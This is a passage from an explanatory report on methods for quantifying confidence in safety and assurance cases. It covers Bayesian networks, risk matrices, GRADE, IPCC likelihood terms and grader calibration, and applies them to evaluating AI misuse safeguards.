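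Some objections concern how the techniques represent an argument. In three of the techniques, the assessor rates evidence by itself, although the same test report may strongly support one claim and barely bear on another. The X-ray example also records the completeness of its list of causes as background context, so doubts about whether the list is complete don't affect the calculation.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on one of these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless there is strong, direct evidence that the technique's results are trustworthy. They do not conclude that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

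### Checking soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't threaten Assurance 2.0, because reviewers judge whether the argument is sound before anyone calculates confidence. Reviewers would not accept a subclaim with 5% confidence as true, so work on the case would stop until somebody corrected it. They would also have dealt with contrary evidence as a defeater, so it would never enter the calculation.

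This protection does not come from the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their new one, are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Their rule for partitioned subclaims, with equal weights, twenty hazards at 0.80 and one at 0.05, gives

(20 × 0.80 + 0.05) / 21 = 0.764.

That is practically the same as the result NASA criticised. The earlier screening does all the work.

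Reviewers can easily screen out a subclaim when they are 5% confident in it, but at 60% it is harder to decide whether to call it true. If they let it through, the average is 0.790, compared with 0.800 if all the subclaims were equally good. Bloomfield and Rushby say numbers help here because they expose subclaims that are true but less certain than others. An assessor would see the less certain subclaim in the list of separate figures, but would hardly notice it in the average.

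Averaging is also the wrong calculation if the claim is that engineers have eliminated all 21 hazards. Confidence in that claim can't exceed confidence in its weakest subclaim, which is 5%. The average of 76.4% would suit a claim that the system can cope with whichever hazard arises next, if all are equally likely. Comparing the average with the weakest subclaim would reveal the error even without the screening.

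Bloomfield and Rushby think the objection about dividing hazards is contrived. In their version, two subclaims with confidence levels of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that arguments usually divide naturally and that smaller pieces deserve less confidence. For example, a tenth of a test campaign is weaker evidence than the whole campaign.

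That answer works for test campaigns, but not always for hazards, because a separate proof for each hazard could be just as convincing as one proof for a group. Their weighted formula gives a better answer. If the ten pieces share the original subclaim's weight of one half, the result is still 72.5%. Someone still has to justify the weights, but the hazards' total weight no longer depends on how many are listed separately.

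The formula handles the incomplete hazard list better. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in completeness, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%. They misquote the study's 0.1% confidence in completeness as 0.01%. With the correct figure, their method gives 0.09%, while the network gives 86.4%. The low result would reveal the problem even if reviewers had missed it.

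### Lower limits and three-valued logic

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, explain why the Bayesian networks went wrong. To calculate the probability of a conclusion, assessors must estimate how likely it is to be true if a premise is false, which they can rarely do reliably. If they enter a high figure, the conclusion remains likely after a crucial premise has failed, as happened with the hazard list.

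Their own method avoids this estimate by counting only the cases where all the premises are true, which gives a lower limit on belief. Like the screening in Assurance 2.0, it also checks the argument's form before any calculation. Nešić and colleagues applied the method to the NASA modifications and report that belief changed as expected. However, like the product rule, it tends to give low figures for long arguments.

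*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) grades claims without numbers. It labels a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and uncertain otherwise. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points clearly one way, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method. An assessor may also assume a claim is true if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

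A parent claim takes the value of its supporting argument if the justification for that step is true. Otherwise, the parent claim is uncertain. In one example, an AI tool finds cracks in photographs about as well as human experts do. Nobody knows whether the experts would find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is uncertain, however good its results on photographs.

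Under this rule, a single worthless proof makes the claim about all 21 hazards uncertain, and merging hazards doesn't change that. But one small open question also produces the same result as twenty serious ones. Hafver and colleagues argue that an assessor should accept neither argument and keep refining both. They have not tested the method on real cases.

They mention that someone could turn the rule into a probability by treating 50% as complete ignorance. If A is confidence in the supporting argument and B is confidence in its justification, the result is A × B + 0.5 × (1 − B). They warn against using it, because the numbers would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. It is still useful for comparing what different methods assume about an incomplete hazard list:

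| Confidence that the list is complete | Network by Zhao and colleagues | Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication | Formula with 50% for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% | 50.0% |

The methods agree when the hazard list is good, but when it is bad, their results depend almost entirely on what they assume about a system with an incomplete list. The assumptions are that such a system is 86.4% likely to be safe, that it deserves no confidence, or that it could equally well be safe or unsafe. None is based on data about such systems.

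### Opinions for a whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic to every part of a safety case. A compositional semantics is a set of rules for deriving the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion. Each link gets two more, one for how much to believe the parent claim if the item below it is true and one for how much to believe it if that item is false.

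The assessor chooses an operation based on how the items support their parent. If the parent needs all of them, the assessor multiplies the opinions. If any one would be enough, the assessor uses the corresponding "or" operation. If the items are repeated evidence for one claim, the assessor fuses the opinions. The assessor can carry an assumption upwards as an explicit condition, or include its effect once and mark it as used, so that nobody discounts the result for it twice.

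Herd and colleagues try this on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. They set each link to a belief of 0.95 if the item below is true and to complete disbelief if it is false. The top claim comes out as follows:

| Opinions about the evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mixed, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
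| complete belief | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even perfect evidence leaves 14% uncertainty, all of it from the links. One of the two lines of support for the first hazard has no evidence, but this does not affect the result, because fusing an opinion with a completely uncertain one leaves the first unchanged. That is reasonable for a spare line of support, but a reader who sees only the top figure will not know that the evidence is missing.

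This design meets the objections about representation. The opinions on each link concern one piece of evidence and one claim, and the effect of assumptions on the result is explicit. Multiplication also prevents good evidence about one hazard from hiding bad evidence about another. Herd and colleagues did not run the NASA counterexamples. They use the same fusion formula that let a weak inspection sway the result for the X-ray machine, but if the machine needs both the software and the timer, multiplication would put disbelief in the top claim at about 56%, instead of the 7% in the NASA variant.

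The objection about input data remains. Herd and colleagues leave open how to obtain the opinions, and larger arguments need more of them. They also note that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. Their procedure requires assessors to repeat the work until confidence is satisfactory, but does not specify what level is satisfactory.

### How many hours a calculation takes

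Diemert and Weber (2026) address the objection about workload in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They model an argument as a regular tree and count the decisions an assessor has to make. They treat a tree of about 350 nodes as typical because six published cases, including the one for the Large Hadron Collider, averaged 370. They compare a Bayesian network method, a Dempster–Shafer method and Certus, their own language for describing how belief in one claim depends on others.

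In the worst case, the assessor specifies everything by hand. In the average case, software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five:

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The estimated hours are based on five minutes for each decision about evidence and thirty seconds for each decision about an argument step. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. Rating the 132 pieces of evidence takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours for Certus and the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because it requires two ratings for each piece of evidence, at five minutes per rating. If an assessor could make both ratings in five minutes, the total would be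 about 15 hours.

Five minutes might be enough to check whether somebody has approved a document, but not to judge how strongly 400 hours of red-teaming support a claim about novices. If each piece of evidence took an hour to assess, the evidence alone would take 132 hours, and the choice between Certus and the Bayesian network would hardly affect the total time.

The model therefore provides a preliminary answer to the objection about scale, but it is not based on observing people do the work. It also leaves out the two techniques that Graydon and Holloway singled out as laborious. For a tree of the same size, with 226 argument steps, the network by Zhao and colleagues would need more than 2,000 probabilities and 226 tables, and the questionnaire technique would need at least 6,700 extra elements.

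## Rating scales and false precision

False precision is reporting finer distinctions than the evidence and method can reliably make, such as extra digits in a calculated confidence figure. One test is whether another defensible method or competent assessor would produce a different digit or grade.

In the running example, multiplying 92%, 90% and 80% gives 66.24%. Another careful assessor might put each figure five points lower, which gives 55%, or five points higher, which gives 78%. Adding up the doubts instead gives 62%. The decimals are therefore meaningless and even the first digit is doubtful, but "more likely than not" holds in every case. For the system with a very doubtful hazard list, the three methods gave 86.4%, 0.09% and 50%, so even "more likely than not" depends on the method.

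A figure can pass the test for one claim but fail it for another. Statisticians who accept the sampling assumptions will all calculate the same bound from the 3,000 clean tests, but competent assessors would disagree widely about whether that bound holds for real attackers.

Coarser grades help, but only up to a point. Suppose two assessors' estimates always differ by 10 percentage points and are otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. On a scale with ten equal grades, they always choose different grades. With five grades they differ 44% of the time, and with two grades 11% of the time. A two-grade scale gives a decision-maker very little information, and a borderline safeguard can still get either grade.

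### The case for numbers and the case against

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the two sides of this argument with two disasters. In 1961, American military chiefs gave a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. By the usual account, the officer behind the phrase meant about 30%, while others took it as encouragement. The invasion failed within days. In 1986, engineers were seriously concerned about how the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters would behave in the cold. Managers relied on numerical estimates that greatly understated the chance of a disaster, and seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

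The case for numbers has four premises:

- Readers understand the same word differently.
- Readers understand a number in the same way.
- Decision-makers have to compare risks and costs, which is easier with numbers.
- The assessor has good grounds for the number.

Experiments strongly support the premise about words and partly support the one about numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider numbers particularly valuable when a developer has to decide how much assurance each part of a system needs, which is when comparison matters most. The premise that the assessor has good grounds fails most often. At NASA, estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and everyone should have recognized from this that nobody knew the figure.

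The case against numbers has three premises:

- Readers take a number to be more exact than it is.
- A number draws attention away from concerns that nobody has quantified.
- Words avoid both problems.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, writes that most people avoid precise numbers because these can imply false precision. That is evidence about how writers behave, and only indirectly about readers. Challenger supports the premise about lost attention, but it is a single case, and managers can also dismiss a concern in words, for example by calling it an acceptable risk. The premise that words avoid these problems is the weakest, because a president who hears "fair chance" still has to decide how likely success is, and nobody else can check that private estimate.

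The objections count against numbers without grounds or ranges. They don't justify replacing a well-supported number with an adjective.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood them. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word in the text. The median answers were:

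| Term | IPCC definition | Without a range in the text | With a range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely" when the text gave no numerical ranges. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding ranges to the text reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. When the experimenters narrowed the range for "very likely" to five points, the span of probabilities that readers considered possible shrank from 23 points to 11.

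Budescu and others repeated the test in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of people understood the terms correctly without figures and 40% with figures. Budescu suggested to them that people may have mixed in their own views about how likely the events were.

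An organisation can also change its definitions to fit ordinary usage. Budescu reports that definitions based on what Americans mean by the words matched about 40% of answers from British and Australian readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Redefining the terms would not help much with safeguards against catastrophes, because the lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would apply to both a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in a million yearly chance of a biological attack.

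People also interpret the same probability phrase differently depending on the event it describes. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes research in which people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Similarly, people put a 30% chance of catching malaria into different words depending on whether they thought the destination was Calcutta or Honolulu. A "low chance" that a classifier fails may likewise suggest a different figure to someone who works on spam filters than to someone who works on weapons.

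Two phrases for the same low probability can affect readers differently. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) found in eight experiments with 4,150 participants that people perceived less scientific consensus behind an outcome called "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability". A reader could therefore mistake a choice of wording for a judgement about the evidence.

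### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood grades along one side and severity grades along the other. Each cell contains an overall grade, such as low, medium or high. *Risk matrices*, an Australian paper on their implied accuracy, notes that people also use them to show that a safety measure works, by grading the risk again with the measure in place.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can give the higher grade to the smaller of two risks. For example, likelihood and severity might each be measured from 0 to 1, with the size of a risk defined as their product. A simple matrix divides each scale at 0.5 and rates a risk high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, although the product is only 0.06. A risk with 0.45 on both scales is rated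 low, but its product is 0.20.

Moving the lines or adding cells can't remove the problem. Any matrix with more than one grade has two neighbouring cells with different grades, and the risk varies along the edge they share. A point just inside the higher-graded cell near the low-risk end of that edge therefore has a smaller risk than a point just inside the lower-graded cell near the high-risk end.

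Errors become more common when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. Every risk that the simple matrix rates low then has a product between 0.125 and about 0.14, while every risk it rates medium has a product below 0.125. The matrix gets every comparison between the two grades wrong. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, a random ranking would do better in such a case.

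*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which the matrix in an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. Cox also calculates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can still separate extremes, as in the simple one above, where any risk rated high is larger than any risk rated low.

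A matrix can misrepresent a safeguard in the same way. Suppose a likelihood above 10% a year is graded high, 1% to 10% is medium, and anything below 1% is low. A safeguard that cuts the likelihood from 11% to 9% moves the grade from high to medium, while one that cuts it from 9% to 1.1% leaves the grade at medium despite removing far more of the risk.

Some organisations number the grades and multiply them. The numbers only give an order, so the product has no clear meaning. Suppose each step on two five-point scales stands for a factor of ten, with level 1 meaning a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for likelihood and one death for severity:

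| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (1 in 10,000) | 3 (100 deaths) | 6 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 (10,000 deaths) | 5 | 0.1 |

Risk A gets the higher score, although risk B would kill ten times as many people on average. Adding the grades would rank the two correctly, because each step stands for a factor of ten and adding steps multiplies those factors. This method works only if every step is the same factor.

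### GRADE

A single grade for a safeguard usually combines how well it works with how good the evidence is. Medical researchers using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) report the size of a treatment's effect and separately rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering it, as *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* sets out. Each has an obvious equivalent for safeguards, though GRADE wasn't designed for them:

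| Reason for lowering certainty | In medicine | For a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew which patients got the drug | Graders missed attacks that succeeded |
| Imprecision | The plausible range includes effects too small to matter | There were too few tests to rule out an unacceptable miss rate |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree | Red teams get different results |
| Indirectness | Trial patients differ from the patients doctors will treat | Testers differ from real novices |
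| Publication bias | Companies withhold unfavourable trials | Developers publish only the tests that went well |

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

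Reviewers can raise their certainty rating for a well-conducted non-randomised study if the effect is large. They consider raising it one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk by more than a factor of five, because other differences between the patients are unlikely to explain so large an effect. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies one level. Reviewers can also raise the rating if the effect increases steadily with dose, or if there is evidence that any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller.

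The tenfold reduction claimed in the running example would qualify for two levels if somebody had observed it among real users. However, the thresholds come from models of medical studies, and patients don't try to get around a treatment as some users try to get around a safeguard. A developer would need separate grounds for applying these thresholds to safeguards.

A certainty grade also depends on the claim being graded. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 6 to 52. If reviewers decide that the smallest important benefit is 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, the whole range is above that threshold and they don't lower certainty for imprecision. If they choose 10, part of the range is below the threshold and they lower it. Readers therefore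 can't interpret the grade unless the report also gives the threshold.

### Whether GRADE's raters agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 25 trained people rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. With two raters, GRADE raised reliability, where 1 is perfect, from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that develops GRADE. With three raters, reliability under GRADE was 0.80 among students and 0.74 among group members. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint grade did not improve reliability.

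*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) reports less agreement among experienced reviewers who used GRADE on three of their own reviews. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, where kappa could not be calculated, the reviewers agreed 58% of the time. They agreed least about precision, with kappas of about 0.2, partly because many outcomes had no accepted threshold for an important effect. They also disagreed about whether to grade evidence from a single study "low" or "very low".

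The two studies used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They suggest that written criteria greatly improve agreement when raters train together, but that using the same named scale does little to guarantee it. Guyatt and colleagues now have reviewers choose the threshold before they rate precision, which should remove one cause of disagreement. Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since raters who follow the same rules can make the same mistake.

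### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC also makes two judgements. Its likelihood terms express a probability, and its confidence levels, from very low to very high, express how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The IPCC's guidance also ties the form of a statement to how much is known. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, reproduce these rules, which could apply to safeguards as follows:

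| What is known | What the authors report | An example for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or nobody can measure it | The amount of evidence and agreement | Its effect on state-backed attackers |
| The direction of an effect | Confidence, where possible | It reduces misuse |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible | It cuts misuse roughly tenfold |
| A range | A likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence | It cuts misuse by a factor of 5 to 20 |
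| A probability | A likelihood, if confidence is at least high | It is 90% likely to cut misuse at least tenfold |
| A whole probability distribution | The curve or its percentiles, if confidence is at least high | The chance of each possible reduction |

Under these rules, a developer could not give a probability just because a form had a box for one. In the running example, the present evidence probably supports only a statement about direction.

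People still confuse the two scales. Some IPCC authors have told interviewers that they consider likelihood and confidence interchangeable. IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". The IPCC defines one range for each term, whatever the confidence, though their reading is a natural one. If experts who write the reports confuse the scales, a board may well read "large effect, low confidence" as "medium effect".

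### Levels that prescribe rigour

Some industrial safety standards have levels that describe how much work the developers had to do. DO-178C, the guidance for commercial aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, such as checking that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has levels A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers choose the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it.

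Unlike the levels of IEC 61508, which are defined by bands of failure probability, these levels show how much rigour the risk called for and, if the developers met the objectives, how much they applied. Common Criteria assurance levels and the levels that researchers have proposed for AI audits are similar in this respect. Two assessors can usually agree on whether somebody carried out a prescribed review, so a grade of this kind often passes the test for false precision, but it fails if a reader converts it into a miss rate.

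In aviation, experience partly fills this gap. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, wrote that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though some incidents came from faulty requirements, which DO-178C doesn't cover. He also noted that the guidance doesn't explicitly justify its objectives, so a developer who wants to use another method has to show that it provides the same assurance without knowing exactly why the original method does. The record also becomes less relevant as systems become less like earlier ones. AI safeguards have no comparable record, so an AI developer who adopted similar levels could truthfully claim to be rigorous, but would need other evidence that its safeguards are effective.

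### Reporting what is uncertain

Developers can report uncertainty in several ways, each of which suits a different kind of doubt:

| Format | In the running example | Best suited to | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | "Confidence is between 55% and 78%" | Inputs with a known spread | Readers don't know what the spread represents |
| Bound | "At most 1 in 1,000 attacks like the tests succeed, with 95% confidence" | Tests with few or no failures | Readers treat the limit as the best estimate |
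| Named grade with written criteria | "Low certainty, because the testers were not novices" | Doubts that are hard to quantify | Readers assume that two safeguards with the same grade are equally good |
| Sensitivity table | Confidence under several sets of inputs | Disagreement about inputs | Readers forget the inputs that the table holds fixed |

An interval can hide disagreement. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that a probability "between .1 and .9" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some experts say 0.1 and others 0.9. If all are unsure, more data may help. If they disagree, a decision-maker should first ask them why. A label such as "medium" hides the same difference, so a report should show the individual judgements when they are far apart.

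Medical reviews often combine formats. *Efficacy and Safety of Safinamide as an Adjunct to Levodopa*, a review of a drug for Parkinson's disease, reports that the drug cut 1.21 more hours than a placebo did from the time each day when symptoms return, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.60. It also gives the number of trials and participants, grades the certainty as moderate, and states that the reason for this grade is risk of bias. A reader who disagrees with the grade can still use the other information.

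For a calculated confidence figure, a sensitivity table is often more useful than an interval because it shows which disagreement matters. This one keeps 92% confidence in the repaired system and varies the other two inputs from the running example:

| Confidence in the recovery plan | 80% confidence in updates | 90% confidence in updates | 95% confidence in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 50% | 52% |
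| 80% | 59% | 66% | 70% |
| 90% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

If the decision requires 90% confidence, every cell is below that threshold and the assessors don't need to resolve their disagreements. If it requires 60%, a recovery plan at 60% always fails and one at 90% always passes, so the assessors should examine the recovery plan first. They need to agree about updates only if they put the recovery plan near 80%.

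## Testing whether graders agree and are calibrated

Every input to a sensitivity table is someone's judgement, such as 90% confidence that updates will not weaken a safeguard. A developer can test these judgements by comparing them across graders and with what later happens.

### Calibration, discrimination and agreement

A grader is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true. If it gives 90% to each of a hundred claims, about 90 of them are true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to true claims than to false ones. Agreement is how closely answers match, either between different graders or across one grader's repeated answers.

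Suppose three graders forecast the probability that each of 20 safeguards will survive its next red-team exercise, and 12 do. A grader's Brier score is the average squared difference between their forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the safeguard survived, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Grader | Forecasts | Safeguards that survived | Brier score |
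|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.240 |
| B | 90% for ten, 30% for the other ten | 9 of the first ten, 3 of the others | 0.150 |
| C | 99% for the same ten as B, 70% for the others | 9 of the first ten, 3 of the others | 0.234 |

Grader A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a developer which safeguards to repair. C ranks the safeguards as well as B does but is overconfident, so it scores hardly better than A. C's fault is easier to correct, because anyone who has C's record can read 99% as 90% and 70% as 30%. No adjustment to A's answers would separate the good safeguards from the bad ones. Two graders who both answered like C would agree perfectly and both be overconfident.

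Checking whether a grader is calibrated at very high confidence requires many scored claims. If a grader gives 99% to 20 claims and all turn out true, the grader may still be right only 95% of the time. The chance of getting 20 true claims out of 20 is 82% at 99% accuracy and 36% at 95%, a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. After 100 true claims, the ratio would be 62. In the seven-day claim that Barrett and colleagues analysed, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, and verifying a grader's calibration at that level would take hundreds of scored claims.

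### Outcomes that arrive soon enough to score

Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a successful biological attack in any six-month period at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100. Ten years without an attack would have a 98% chance if the first figure is right and an 82% chance if the second is, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. The ratio would reach 20 after about 165 years without an attack.

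*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that calibration training is especially important for experts who assess biological risk. Evaluators of cyber risk can consult records of past attacks, but sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts have to reason about events that have never occurred.

A developer can instead ask graders to forecast nearer outcomes that bear on the same safeguard:

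| Forecast | Time until the answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The next red team will find a reliable bypass within 400 expert hours | weeks | Attackers who work longer or share what they find |
| The fix will still stop reworded versions of the old bypass after 60 days | two months | Entirely new bypasses |
| The monitors will catch at least 15 of 20 planted cases of misuse | days | Misuse unlike the planted cases |

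The developer can plant a case by having someone pose as a customer and misuse the assistant without warning the monitors. In the running example, the monitors confirmed no misuse in four months. How strongly that counted as evidence depended on the chance that they would have confirmed a real case, and that chance was a guess. If the monitors confirmed 6 of 20 planted cases, the developer could replace the guess with an estimate of 30% and a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%.

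Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement at many points in their hypothetical safety case, and a developer could check some of these judgements in the same way. For example, their experts judge that novices gain nothing from having more than three requests answered a day. A developer could give novices a harmless project of similar difficulty and see whether those who get ten answers a day progress faster than those who get three. The developer has no comparable way to check how many people will attempt an attack each year.

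Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If graders give a safeguard a 40% chance of surviving a red team, the developer will probably strengthen it before the test, and the graders will look too pessimistic. To score them fairly, the developer has to test the version they graded. It should also let somebody else choose the red team, because a weak team would make optimistic graders look good. Even then, graders who accurately predict how hired testers will do may still misjudge real attackers.

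### An experiment with students

*Support for argument structures review and assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes the student experiment that Graydon and Holloway found. Cyra and Górski gave 31 final-year master's students in information technology a two-hour lecture and then five short arguments each. The students were told how strong the premises were and rated the conclusion on two scales. One had six levels of confidence, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", and the other had four levels, from "rejectable" to "acceptable". Each student made 50 ratings and then repeated ten of them.

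Cyra and Górski compared the students' repeated answers with each other, and the students' answers with the results of their own formulas. The differences below are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight. A value of 1 is one step on the scale:

| How the premises support the conclusion | Repeat difference: confidence | Repeat difference: acceptability | Difference from formula: confidence | Difference from formula: acceptability |
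|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments for the same conclusion | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Premises that each add some support | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A student who answered "high confidence" could therefore easily answer "very high" or "low" the next time, given the same argument and the same premise ratings. If people who grade safeguards are equally inconsistent, a one-grade difference between two safeguards may mean nothing.

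Cyra and Górski are too generous in concluding that their formulas did as well as these data allowed. They reason that the formulas matched the students about as closely as the students matched themselves. But a student's repeated ratings both contain random error, while in a comparison with a formula only the student's rating does. If the errors are independent, a perfect formula would differ from the students' ratings by only about 71% (1/√2) of the difference between a student's repeated ratings. For separate arguments, that would be 0.73 of a confidence level, well below the 1.06 that Cyra and Górski found.

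The experiment also makes the formulas look better than they are because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, Cyra and Górski used the students' answers to decide what number each verbal grade stood for and then tested the formulas on those same answers. They also dropped seven of the 31 questionnaires, some because the answers were incomplete and others because they seemed unreasonable, which probably made the students look more consistent.

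"Accuracy" in this experiment meant closeness to the students' opinions, so the results can't show that either the students or the formulas were right. They also don't show whether people can judge evidence, because the students were given the ratings of the premises. The published figures don't compare students with one another, and experienced assessors might do better or worse than the students.

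### A survey and some interviews

The other study that Graydon and Holloway found was a survey by Nair and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire technique mentioned earlier. Twenty-one safety experts watched a presentation and then said how much they agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

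None of the surveyed experts disagreed, even though the technique can give a high score to a list of hazards compiled by incompetent engineers. Graydon and Holloway suggest that the experts may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experts also had no data on how well the technique worked, so the survey measured its appeal to them rather than its accuracy.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners from industries such as carmaking, aviation and defence, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters, and 9 had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and one had a positive one.

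The critics doubted that the methods produced trustworthy results or that anyone could reliably turn complex evidence into numbers. One asked whom to believe if two assessors entered very different figures. The supporter, who had used Bayesian networks, found that experts gave more useful answers when they could react to an existing estimate, even an arbitrary one. That may make the task easier, but an arbitrary figure can also pull answers towards it.

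Practitioners had doubts about their preferred methods too. One thought the field relied too much on peer review, and others didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. Another said a systematic search for doubts had revealed about 25 problems that the company's earlier safety cases had missed. This is some evidence that searching for defeaters finds real faults, but it is one person's account and doesn't show how many faults remained.

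The interviews show what these practitioners use and prefer, but not which methods give correct answers. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Diemert, Shortt and Weber recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. They also asked open questions, so some interviewees may have used methods they didn't think to mention.

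In their analysis of the transcripts, two analysts separately labelled each passage by topic and agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed labels. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 97%. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but only the 57% measures how closely the analysts agreed when working independently. For the same reason, a developer whose reviewers agree on a joint grade should keep the grades they gave before they met.

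### Three tests for a grading method

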